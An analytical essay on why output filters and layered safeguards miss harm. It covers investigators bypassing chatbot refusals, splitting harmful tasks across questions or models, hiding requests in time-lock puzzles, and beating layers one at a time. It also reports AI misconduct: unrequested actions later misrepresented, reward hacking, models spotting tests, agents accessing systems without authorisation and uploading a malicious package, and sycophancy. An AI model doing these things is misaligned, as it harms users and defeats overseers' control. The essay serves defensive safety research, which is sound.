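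All four chatbots provided information that GAO judged could feasibly be used to plan an attack, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, including refusals, removed content and account suspensions, but investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Although none of the information was new, GAO saw a danger that the chatbots could assemble it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

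The details in the full report make this a good example of an adaptive attack. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as people with limited knowledge of AI and began with prepared prompts from published sources, including academic studies. Those prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, choosing each follow-up based on the previous answer. GAO had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a result, but it never needed half that time.

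A test that used only the prepared prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score.

GAO's 12 hours are not directly comparable with AISI's seven. GAO wanted one feasible plan from each chatbot, while AISI wanted a technique that would work across many requests. Bombs and power grids are also outside the subject that AISI found best defended. Each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios, and GAO did not publish which chatbot produced which plan, so the tests can't rank the companies. Professional investigators may also be more persistent than the people they pretended to be. Even so, the results are strong evidence that someone can get past these safeguards without a research laboratory or a new technique.

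According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO could not tell whether the deletions were a safeguard or an error. Suspending an account afterward can prevent further attempts, but it doesn't stop the user from using answers they have already read.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that only three of them, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO's investigators still obtained an attack plan that GAO considered feasible. Those three responses may have contained most of the information the plan needed. If they didn't, the investigators must have built the plan largely from responses that complied with the policy, and a filter that enforced the policy perfectly on each response would have let most of that information through.

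## Which failures can an output filter not recognise?

GAO's investigators may have got their attack plan from ChatGPT largely through responses that each complied with OpenAI's policy. A more accurate filter can't stop harm that is not visible in any one response. A classifier could easily recognise other failures, but nobody has trained one to do so because nobody has thought to look for them.

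### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose the host of a murder-mystery party sets up a chatbot that may discuss the clues but must never name the murderer. A guest learns that the murderer is left-handed, which fits four of the eight suspects. The next clue, that the murderer came by train, fits two of those four, and the last, that the murderer wears glasses, leaves one. A filter that blocks names would pass all three replies. To stop the guest, the filter would need a record of the earlier clues and information about the suspects, and it would have to block a clue that doesn't identify the murderer on its own. The guest could still get the last clue by asking from a friend's phone if the filter didn't link the two conversations.

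*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the term mosaic prompts for requests that split a harmful task into pieces. A filter that judges each reply separately can't stop them, however accurate it is, because each piece is permissible on its own. The user has to know how to combine the pieces, though the model may be able to explain that too.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure what a series of answers gives away. If p₀ is the probability that an attacker assigns to the correct answer beforehand, and p is the probability afterwards, then:

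leakage = p × log(p / p₀)

At the party, p₀ is 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, the leakage is 0.25 after the first clue, 1 after the second and 3 after the third. Each clue halves the list of suspects, but the last one accounts for two-thirds of the total leakage.

They tested this on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, using only questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged when someone asked them directly. A small model split each question into innocent-looking sub-questions, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. Llama Guard checked everything that went in and came out. For comparison, they adapted an existing jailbreak, PAIR, in which the small model keeps rewording its request until it gets through:

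| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, sub-questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Alarms per attack, sub-questions | Alarms per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The sub-questions leaked more and set off fewer alarms in every row, although the difference in leakage for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. An attack typically took six exchanges, so the lowest alarm rate is about one alarm in 200 exchanges. Choosing the right answer from a list is a long way from making a weapon, and the experiment does not measure how much the leaked knowledge would help someone make one.

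The same paper proves that any mechanism that guarantees a limit on leakage makes the model less useful. One such mechanism withholds replies at random, more often when the replies could leak more. At the party, honest guests would sometimes ask for an ordinary clue and get nothing.

An attacker can also divide a task between models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by trying to produce code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a strong model at the time, refused and never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, attempted the task but succeeded at most 3% of the time. When Claude wrote ordinary, secure code and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 43%. A filter on Claude's output would have had nothing to block, because that code was secure.

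The gain depended on which models were paired. Another open model, Mixtral, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the results. All these models are now old, but dividing a task this way works whenever the hard part is harmless and the forbidden part is easy.

A red team can find such combinations by testing several models together, as the paper recommends. Fixing them is harder, since no developer wants to stop its model from writing secure code. Glukhov and Shumailov's team suggest handling them the way security staff handle problems they can't eliminate, such as by controlling who has access and monitoring users over time. Monitoring helps only if enough of the pieces pass through one company's accounts.

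### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. *LLM Censorship* begins with Rice's theorem. By this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

If a chatbot can write any program, no filter can always tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. For example, a program might run a second program and delete the user's files if the second one ever finishes. To classify the first program, a filter has to determine whether the second will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

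The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues concede, it does not technically apply to real computers. It also rules out only a filter that never misses and never raises a false alarm. A filter that blocked every program whose behaviour it couldn't establish would have no misses, though it would raise a great many false alarms. The theorem helps explain why malicious software is hard to detect, but it has no bearing on how often a filter will miss an insult.

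The second theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse. For any innocent text and any forbidden one, some code turns the second into the first. A filter that must block every text that could decode to a forbidden one therefore has to block everything, and if it lets one text through, it has to let them all through.

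The weak point in this argument is the phrase "could be", because real filters act on probabilities. A classifier that reads both the prompt and the output may also find the instructions for the code in the prompt.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to reach a stronger result. Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but very little time to set. The solver squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The setter knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to skip most of the work.

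For example, let n be 77, which is 7 × 11, and start from 2. Squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024 (2¹⁰) modulo 77. The setter divides 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16 in one step. The number 77 is easy to factor, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a product of two large enough primes on an ordinary computer.

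In the paper's first theorem, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving a puzzle unlocks it, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random-looking word choices of an ordinary prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers both, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the filter fails even if it runs no faster than the model.

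The theorem about output filters is more surprising, because it covers filters that use more computing than the model. For any harmless model, there is another that runs about as fast and produces harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The second model outputs puzzles that are too long for any such filter to solve. The proof defines harm using an "oracle" that represents how the world responds to an output. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this oracle.

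Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct for their first theorem may be contrived, and that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. The output theorem poorly describes a person extracting instructions to follow, because someone without a secret key couldn't read the hidden message either. It fits better where the harm lies in the consequences, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

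The paper defends contrived examples by pointing to a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, but the paper's conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe goes further than its theorems. The theorems prove that some models defeat every efficient filter, and a developer's own model may not be one of them. The first theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings, while the probe in Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers reads them directly.

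None of these proofs gives a miss rate. They should discourage anyone from promising a perfect filter, especially for a model that might be working against its developer, but they are all compatible with a filter that misses 1% of harmful replies.

### Errors that surface later

A harmful output can get past a filter without any cryptography if the evidence of harm does not exist yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, confidently named a different earthquake, and repeated the error when the user objected. A filter without current information cannot tell that answer from a correct one.

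Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT didn't ask which the user meant and wrote code that deleted whole rows. The code worked as designed, and the mistake became apparent only after the user ran it and lost the data. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it, though any one of those offers would have been polite on its own.

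OpenAI found these cases by having AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. An output filter can't use this signal because it runs before the user reacts. Reviewing conversations afterwards is too late to help the person who lost the data, but it can prevent the same mistake from happening to others.

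Failures are harder for an output filter to recognise in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took series of steps that could each look acceptable but together produced results nobody would have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it.

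OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be minor. The full record therefore reveals some harm that can't be seen in a single step, but the monitor still has to recognise where the steps are leading before the last one is taken.

### Deciding what counts as false

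A developer can't train a classifier until someone has decided what it should detect. Casper and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched GPT-3 for false statements. With an off-the-shelf true/false classifier, their search turned up toxic text that made no factual claims. Their alternative was to have people label GPT-3's own output.

The researchers collected 20,000 statements, and two people labelled each one according to whether a typical person would know it to be true or false. Looking through the samples, the researchers realised they needed a third label, "neither", for opinions and for vague or obscure claims. Of the statements, 60% counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither.

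The two labellers agreed on only 60.5% of the statements. On 27.7%, only one chose "neither", and on the remaining 11.7% or so, one chose "true" and the other "false". This disagreement limits the accuracy that any filter can score. A filter can match at most one of two labellers who disagree, so even the best possible filter would match a label picked at random from each pair only about 80% of the time.

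Common knowledge also differs from truth. The myth that camels store water in their humps is labelled true, while the fact that the blue whale is the largest animal ever is labelled "neither". A filter trained on these labels would let through the popular misconceptions that a developer might most want to stop.

Casper and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels and used it to guide a new search. The classifier rated 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of the replies the search produced. The successful prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, and the replies resembled political misinformation. When the researchers used labels from ChatGPT instead of people, the search again produced replies with no apparent tendency to be false.

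This is strong evidence that a poor definition can ruin a search. The evidence that the better definition worked is weaker, because the 74% is the classifier's own rating. On validation data, the classifier recognised only 44% of the statements that people considered false. It had also seen very little about politics. None of the statements labelled false in its training data mentioned Republicans, and only one mentioned Obama. The researchers believe it had learned to recognise political falsehoods anyway, but it may instead have given high scores to unfamiliar text. Many of the replies they print are garbled fragments, such as one about "President Donald Trudeau". Human labels for the replies the search produced would help settle the question.

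The team also knew from the start that it was looking for falsehoods. Reading the output helped it define a known problem better, which is easier than noticing a problem nobody had in mind. The researchers suggest testing their method on that harder task.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with a fault that its tests had not measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on the 28th. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

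OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of the tests that decided whether to release a model tracked it. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

An output filter would probably have caught only the worst flattering replies, such as encouragement for an obviously dangerous plan. Most of the others look just like deserved praise. The fault is that the praise depends too little on the quality of the work. A tester can expose this by comparing the replies to a strong essay and a weak one, or to the same essay presented first as their own and then as a stranger's. A filter checks one reply to one user, so it can't make these comparisons.

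User feedback was no better a safeguard. OpenAI believes a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem, since people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The company later began looking for users whose mood gets worse, but this might also miss flattery, at least until the bad advice has had its effect.

After the reversal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It had been possible to write such a test all along.

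### Audits for unexpected behaviour

Developers now use AI models to look for failures that their ordinary tests don't cover. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called SURF, which starts from a short description of a fault, such as contradicting the user without good reason. SURF combines features like "the query is in Russian" into prompts, scores the replies from 0 to 100, and reuses the features that led to high scores. A full search can try more than 100,000 prompts.

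Some of the failures would be hard to anticipate. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a worried parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle about a donkey. In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts caused them in GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. SURF selected these prompts because they caused failures, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users encounter them. The failures did recur when the researchers reworded prompts and sampled many new replies, generally at rates in the tens of percent.

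Even with a perfect classifier, a filter would do little about most of these failures, because it can only withhold or reroute a reply. If it withholds a needless refusal, the user still has no answer. Murray and colleagues traced similar faults in an open model, Tülu 3, to accidental patterns in its training data, which developers can correct.

SURF needs a description of the failure, so it can find unexpected triggers only for failures that someone has already named. More open-ended audits are less reliable. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator examined a model trained to have a hidden goal. It identified the goal in 13% of its attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Even four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success,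 so the investigators probably either repeated one another's mistakes or had correct answers dropped when their findings were pooled.

Tests like this can also be easier than a real audit. In *AuditBench* (2026), one version of the instructions tells the investigator that the model definitely has a planted quirk. A developer with a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find or when to stop looking.

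Broad audits of ordinary models have still found patterns that no one planted. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tests a model in 181 simulated situations, each run with two different AI auditors, and uses three models to score the transcripts. The researchers noticed in the transcripts for xAI's Grok 4 that the model would take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned. They also found that many models could detect that they were being tested, which can make a model look safer than it is.

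OpenAI avoids part of that problem by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Applied in retrospect to GPT-5.1, this method would have revealed "calculator hacking", a new form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model), before the release.

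The study's threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic. By the rule of three, finding no examples in 100,000 replies would support a rate below that threshold, if the auditor could recognise every case. A behaviour just under the threshold could still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

### Does the list of failures settle?

Someone who favours filters can answer much of this well, because people can often build a detector for a failure quickly once they have described it. Anthropic introduced the first version of Petri as a way to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work. Williams and colleagues turn each new kind of misbehaviour into a written instruction for an AI grader. On this view, developers need to explore only until they stop finding new kinds of failure, and can then rely on filters.

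A failure that can be described may still be hard to measure accurately. OpenAI knew about calculator hacking when it forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do it, but it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and the live service, which better engineering might remove.

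A team can estimate whether its list of failure kinds is complete by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once and dividing by the total number of failures found. The result, the Good–Turing estimate, is roughly the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If a team has logged 200 failures and ten of them are the only examples of their kind, about 5% of further failures should be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that the model, its users and the method of search stay the same. It also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds.

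*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) offers slight evidence that a list of failure types can stop growing. The researchers already knew six families of rewording that made language models get exam questions wrong. They then ran a broader search on 241 questions, without telling the program that wrote the rewordings to use those families. The search found new examples but no new reusable family. It tested one model on multiple-choice questions, a much narrower task than most chatbots have.

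A list of failures can also stop growing because the search is too weak. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) improved an automated auditor and tested it on eight behaviours in four models. It beat the standard version in 30 of the 32 behaviour-model combinations, and showed that more models had harmful behaviours than earlier results suggested.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents, all during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

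Anthropic's tests before release had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Yet Anthropic concluded that the underlying faults were recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, both of which it had already described in milder forms. Those descriptions had given little warning of where the faults would appear or how much damage they could do.

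The case also partly supports filtering. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such exercises, and Anthropic found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A filter for a familiar harm can therefore stop a failure in a situation that nobody thought to test. Other monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

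A new model can fail in ways missing from a list of known failures that seemed complete. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that tests for shorter tasks had missed, because earlier models had tended to give up when they met an obstacle. New releases also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its best model so far on its automated audit, but then recorded a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1. A developer who stops looking for new failures once the list has settled would have to start again with each new model, and whenever an existing model takes on a new kind of work.

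## Do extra layers catch what one filter misses?

A failure that gets past a filter may still run into another safeguard. Large AI companies usually combine several:

1. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
2. Input and output classifiers check the user's text and the model's reply.
3. Probes read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing.
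4. Account controls restrict or ban particular users, or reserve some abilities for approved ones.
5. Staff or other models review logs afterwards for misuse that got through.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers it an open question whether refusal training and similar methods can be made reliable, which is one reason to also put detectors around the model. The layers can also pass information to each other. If a classifier flags a possible request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

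### How much a second classifier adds

Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, and the service blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. But if the output classifier misses 60% of what the input classifier missed, both miss 10% × 60% = 6%. For 1,000 harmful exchanges, that would look like this:

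| | Output classifier catches | Output classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Input classifier misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Tested alone, the output classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges. It catches only 40% of those that the input classifier lets through, which are the only ones the service needs it to catch. A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect the output classifier to miss 10 of every 100 harmful exchanges that reach it, but it would miss 60.

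If two filters each catch all 3,000 harmful examples in a test, each probably has a miss rate below 0.1%. Multiplying those rates gives one in a million without a larger test, but only if the filters' misses are independent. Otherwise, the test supports only 0.1% for the pair. To show one in a million directly, the developer would need about 3 million harmful examples, with at least one filter catching each of them.

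In a cascade, a better detector checks only what a lightweight one flags, so the extra layer does not reduce misses at all. A harmful exchange escapes if either detector misses it, and with the numbers in the table, 140 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges would escape. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues kept the lightweight detector's misses low by choosing a threshold at which it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming.

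### Why the same requests get past several layers

Unrelated layers can still tend to miss the same requests. Suppose one harmful request in six is hard to recognise, and each classifier independently misses 60% of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each classifier then misses 10% of all harmful requests, and both miss 6%, as in the table. Adding a third classifier of the same kind would reduce this to 3.6%. Reaching 0.1% would take about ten such classifiers, but only three if their misses were independent across all harmful requests.

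Requests with an openly stated purpose are easier for both the model and a separate monitor to recognise. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used 647 series of requests of varying explicitness, and its title states its main finding. A monitor can therefore do very well on blatant requests yet add little to a model that would have refused them anyway.

Shared training data adds to the overlap. If two classifiers learn from the same synthetic examples, and none of those examples is in Welsh, both may miss harmful requests in Welsh. Buying the second classifier from another company may not solve this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier studies that found correlated errors in language models from different vendors. Software engineers met a similar problem decades ago with multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same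 program in the hope of making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently and found that they did not.

If two layers miss the same requests because of a gap in their shared training data, a differently trained classifier should help, but it may not if the requests are hard for any detector. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tried to separate the effect of difficulty from other causes of overlap, but its data were inconclusive.

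Layers can also fail together when they are connected. An attacker whose account looks ordinary avoids both OpenAI's account restrictions and the extra caution that GPT-6 Astra applies to flagged users. Similarly, log reviewers who read only what the filter flagged will never see what it missed.

An attacker makes the overlap worse by choosing requests that the layers miss. In the example with hard requests, 6% of ordinary harmful requests get past both classifiers, but an attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both 36% of the time. An attacker who reuses a successful prompt may get past both every time, even if the two classifiers' misses are independent in ordinary traffic.

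In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a layered open-source pipeline. It stopped the standard attacks on the most serious requests, but an attack that targeted its layers in turn got through. The pipeline refused 15% of harmless queries, far more than most real services could accept, so the conditions favoured the defender. But the researchers used only small open models, and some commercial systems have since held up better, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

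### Combining a probe with a classifier

Layers are more likely to make different mistakes if they examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with two classifiers that read the text of the exchange, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of its size.

The probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations. The researchers estimate that this needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

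They combined two detectors by taking a weighted average of their scores:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two detectors' scores, which have no upper limit, and α is the weight on z₁. Averaging helps when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each detector alone needs a threshold of 4 to avoid too many false alarms. If harmless exchanges rarely score high on both, the average might need a threshold of only 3. The combination would then block an exchange that scores 3.5 on each, which neither detector would block alone.

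The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the smallest share of attacks, substantially less than either did alone. Combining the two ordinary classifiers helped only modestly and cost more. Every system refused 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, so the better result did not come from blocking more of them.

The researchers also ranked the red-team exchanges by each detector's score. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than the two ordinary classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though the probe had learned from about a quarter of the same training data, with labels from another classifier. Shared training data evidently did not force the detectors to make the same mistakes. The most likely explanation is that the activations contain information that the ordinary classifiers do not extract from the text.

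The test reused the roughly 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges from the test of single detectors, so it did not measure how well the combination resists an attacker who is trying to beat it. If those red-teamers had faced only ordinary classifiers, their attacks would also have made the probe look better than it is, because nobody had tried to evade the probe. A rank correlation is also calculated across all the exchanges, so it does not give the share of one detector's misses that the other catches.

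Two other problems probably matter less. The researchers chose the value of α that worked best on the test set, which tends to make a combination look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. They also counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged the exchange at any point, even if some harmful text had already come out, so attacks may succeed more often than reported.

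In the bounty test of the finished system, attackers could adapt, and they found one serious vulnerability. Nobody ran the same test with one of the two detectors removed, so the result doesn't show how much of the system's resistance came from combining them.

### More layers, more false alarms

Each layer can also block harmless requests that the others would allow. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers, although all of them refused the same share of general conversations.

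*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often 100 harmless prompts went unanswered under several safeguards. Without any safeguard, the model refused 8% of them. Adding either a separate guard model or one of the probes raised the unanswered share to 26%. With a prompt that primed the model to refuse, the share was 39%, although that prompt blocks nothing itself. These estimates are rough because the sample was small, and the 95% interval for the guard model runs from 18% to 35%. The researchers also matched the harmless prompts to harmful ones, so the rates on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

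A developer who limits total false alarms has to make each filter less sensitive when adding another. In the earlier example, where a filter's scores follow two bell curves, a single filter allowed to block 0.1% of harmless exchanges misses about 11% of harmful ones. Two such filters, each allowed to block 0.05%, miss about 15% each. If their misses are independent, only 2.3% of harmful exchanges get past both. But if one filter misses 60% of what the other missed, 9% get past both, which is hardly better than the single filter. If that share is above about 72%, more harmful exchanges get through with two filters than with one.

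That calculation assumes the filters never wrongly block the same exchange. If their false alarms overlap, each can be somewhat more sensitive, which makes the extra filter more worthwhile.

### Which layer refused?

A user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, including the filters. It runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, because someone with bad intentions could do the same.

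A closed model's refusal rate in the index can therefore combine the work of two layers:

R = r + (1 − r)s

The model refuses some harmful requests, and the filter stops some of the rest. A combined refusal rate of 95% could come from a model that refuses 95% and has no filter, or from one that refuses 50% and has a filter that stops 90% of the remainder. Both would protect users equally in the test, but if the filter failed or someone stole the weights, the second model would answer half of the harmful requests.

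Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the provider's API, the service that other programs use to reach the model, from refusals by the model itself. One source can produce far more refusals than the other. *RefusalBench* gave 19 models the same biology prompts in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8% carried the same safety-policy code. The study attributes them mainly to the service it used to reach the models, rather than to the models' weights.

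Claude might have refused those prompts even without the filter. When a filter stops a request first, nobody learns what the model would have done. Suppose an input filter and a model overlapped in the same way as the two classifiers in the table. If the filter acted first, it would account for 900 refusals and the model for 40. If the model acted first and the filter checked only what the model was willing to answer, the model would account for 900 and the filter for 40. In both cases, removing either layer would let through 40 more harmful requests. A developer can measure each layer's contribution by switching layers off one at a time, but outside testers usually can't.

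### Telling users which layer blocked them

A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough.

A refusal message that identifies which layer blocked the request can help an attacker beat the layers one at a time. If three independent layers each miss 10% of an attacker's attempts, getting past all three at once takes 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about 30, provided that a change that beats one layer doesn't undo the progress on another. If the service suspends accounts after 20 blocked requests, that attacker needs about two accounts instead of 50. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that their attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request, so their main result may overstate the danger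 to a service that hides this.

Hiding which layer blocked a request makes the refusal less useful to honest users, because they have to guess what to do next. If the model refused, the user may only need to explain the purpose of the request. A biologist whose work triggers a classifier should report a false alarm or apply for verified access, while a user with a restricted account needs to appeal. At the 1.9% precision in the earlier example, about 98% of the people the filter blocked would be innocent.

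A standard message would also have to replace the model's own refusals, which can explain the problem and offer an alternative. Outside researchers would also lose information. *RefusalBench* could trace Anthropic's refusals to a safety policy only because the service returned a reason code.

A developer can still tell users that a safeguard blocked their request without saying which one. The message could include a reference number that support staff can match to the layer, and verified users could get the full reason. An attacker could also contact support, but sending 30 support requests is much slower and more conspicuous than sending 30 automated prompts.

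## How has layered moderation failed in practice?

Social media companies ran layered filters for years before chatbots became popular. Leaks, lawsuits and legally required reports have revealed more detail about how those layers failed than is available for AI systems. In several of the worst cases, the detector worked but the company did little with the result.

Large platforms such as Facebook moderate a new post in roughly this order. Software compares any photo or video with a list of known illegal files. Classifiers then score the post for hate speech, nudity, fraud and so on, and the platform may remove it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Once the post is up, other users can report it. A user who keeps breaking the rules collects strikes and may eventually lose access, but can appeal.

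### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gives the company's account. The live video had fewer than 200 views, and none of the viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it, and someone on the web forum 8chan had already posted a link to a copy.

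Facebook then computed a hash of the video, a short code derived from its contents, so that its software could recognise similar copies. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload. People posted the other roughly 300,000 before Facebook removed them, a figure that also appears in an analysis by Just Security.

So the upload filter missed about a fifth of the copies of a video that Facebook already had. The true miss rate must be higher, because the 1.5 million includes only copies that Facebook eventually found. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that some copies were still on the site a year later.

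Many copies differed from the original, and Facebook shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through an industry database. Screen recordings were harder to recognise, so Facebook added software that also used the sound. A red team could have found this weakness beforehand by filming a banned video off a screen and uploading the result. It could also have shown that no classifier reliably recognised the attack itself. In 2021, internal documents described in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* still listed first-person shooting videos among the content Facebook's AI could not consistently identify.

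The 29 minutes would have been harder to predict, because they depended on what a few hundred viewers chose to do.

### A 97% rate that was not a catch rate

The 2021 documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving Facebook. At the time, Facebook was reporting that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user complained. But in March 2021 its own staff had estimated that automated removals covered only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech and 0.6% of views of violence and incitement. According to another internal document, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, Facebook deleted less than 5% of all the hate speech posted, and even that estimate was optimistic.

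Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts. Classifiers remove 39 of them, and reviewers remove ten more after complaints, so the classifiers account for 39 of 49 removals, or about 80%. If the company gives reviewers less time for complaints and they remove only one, the classifiers' share rises to 39 of 40, or 97.5%, even though the classifiers are no better and nine more hateful posts stay up.

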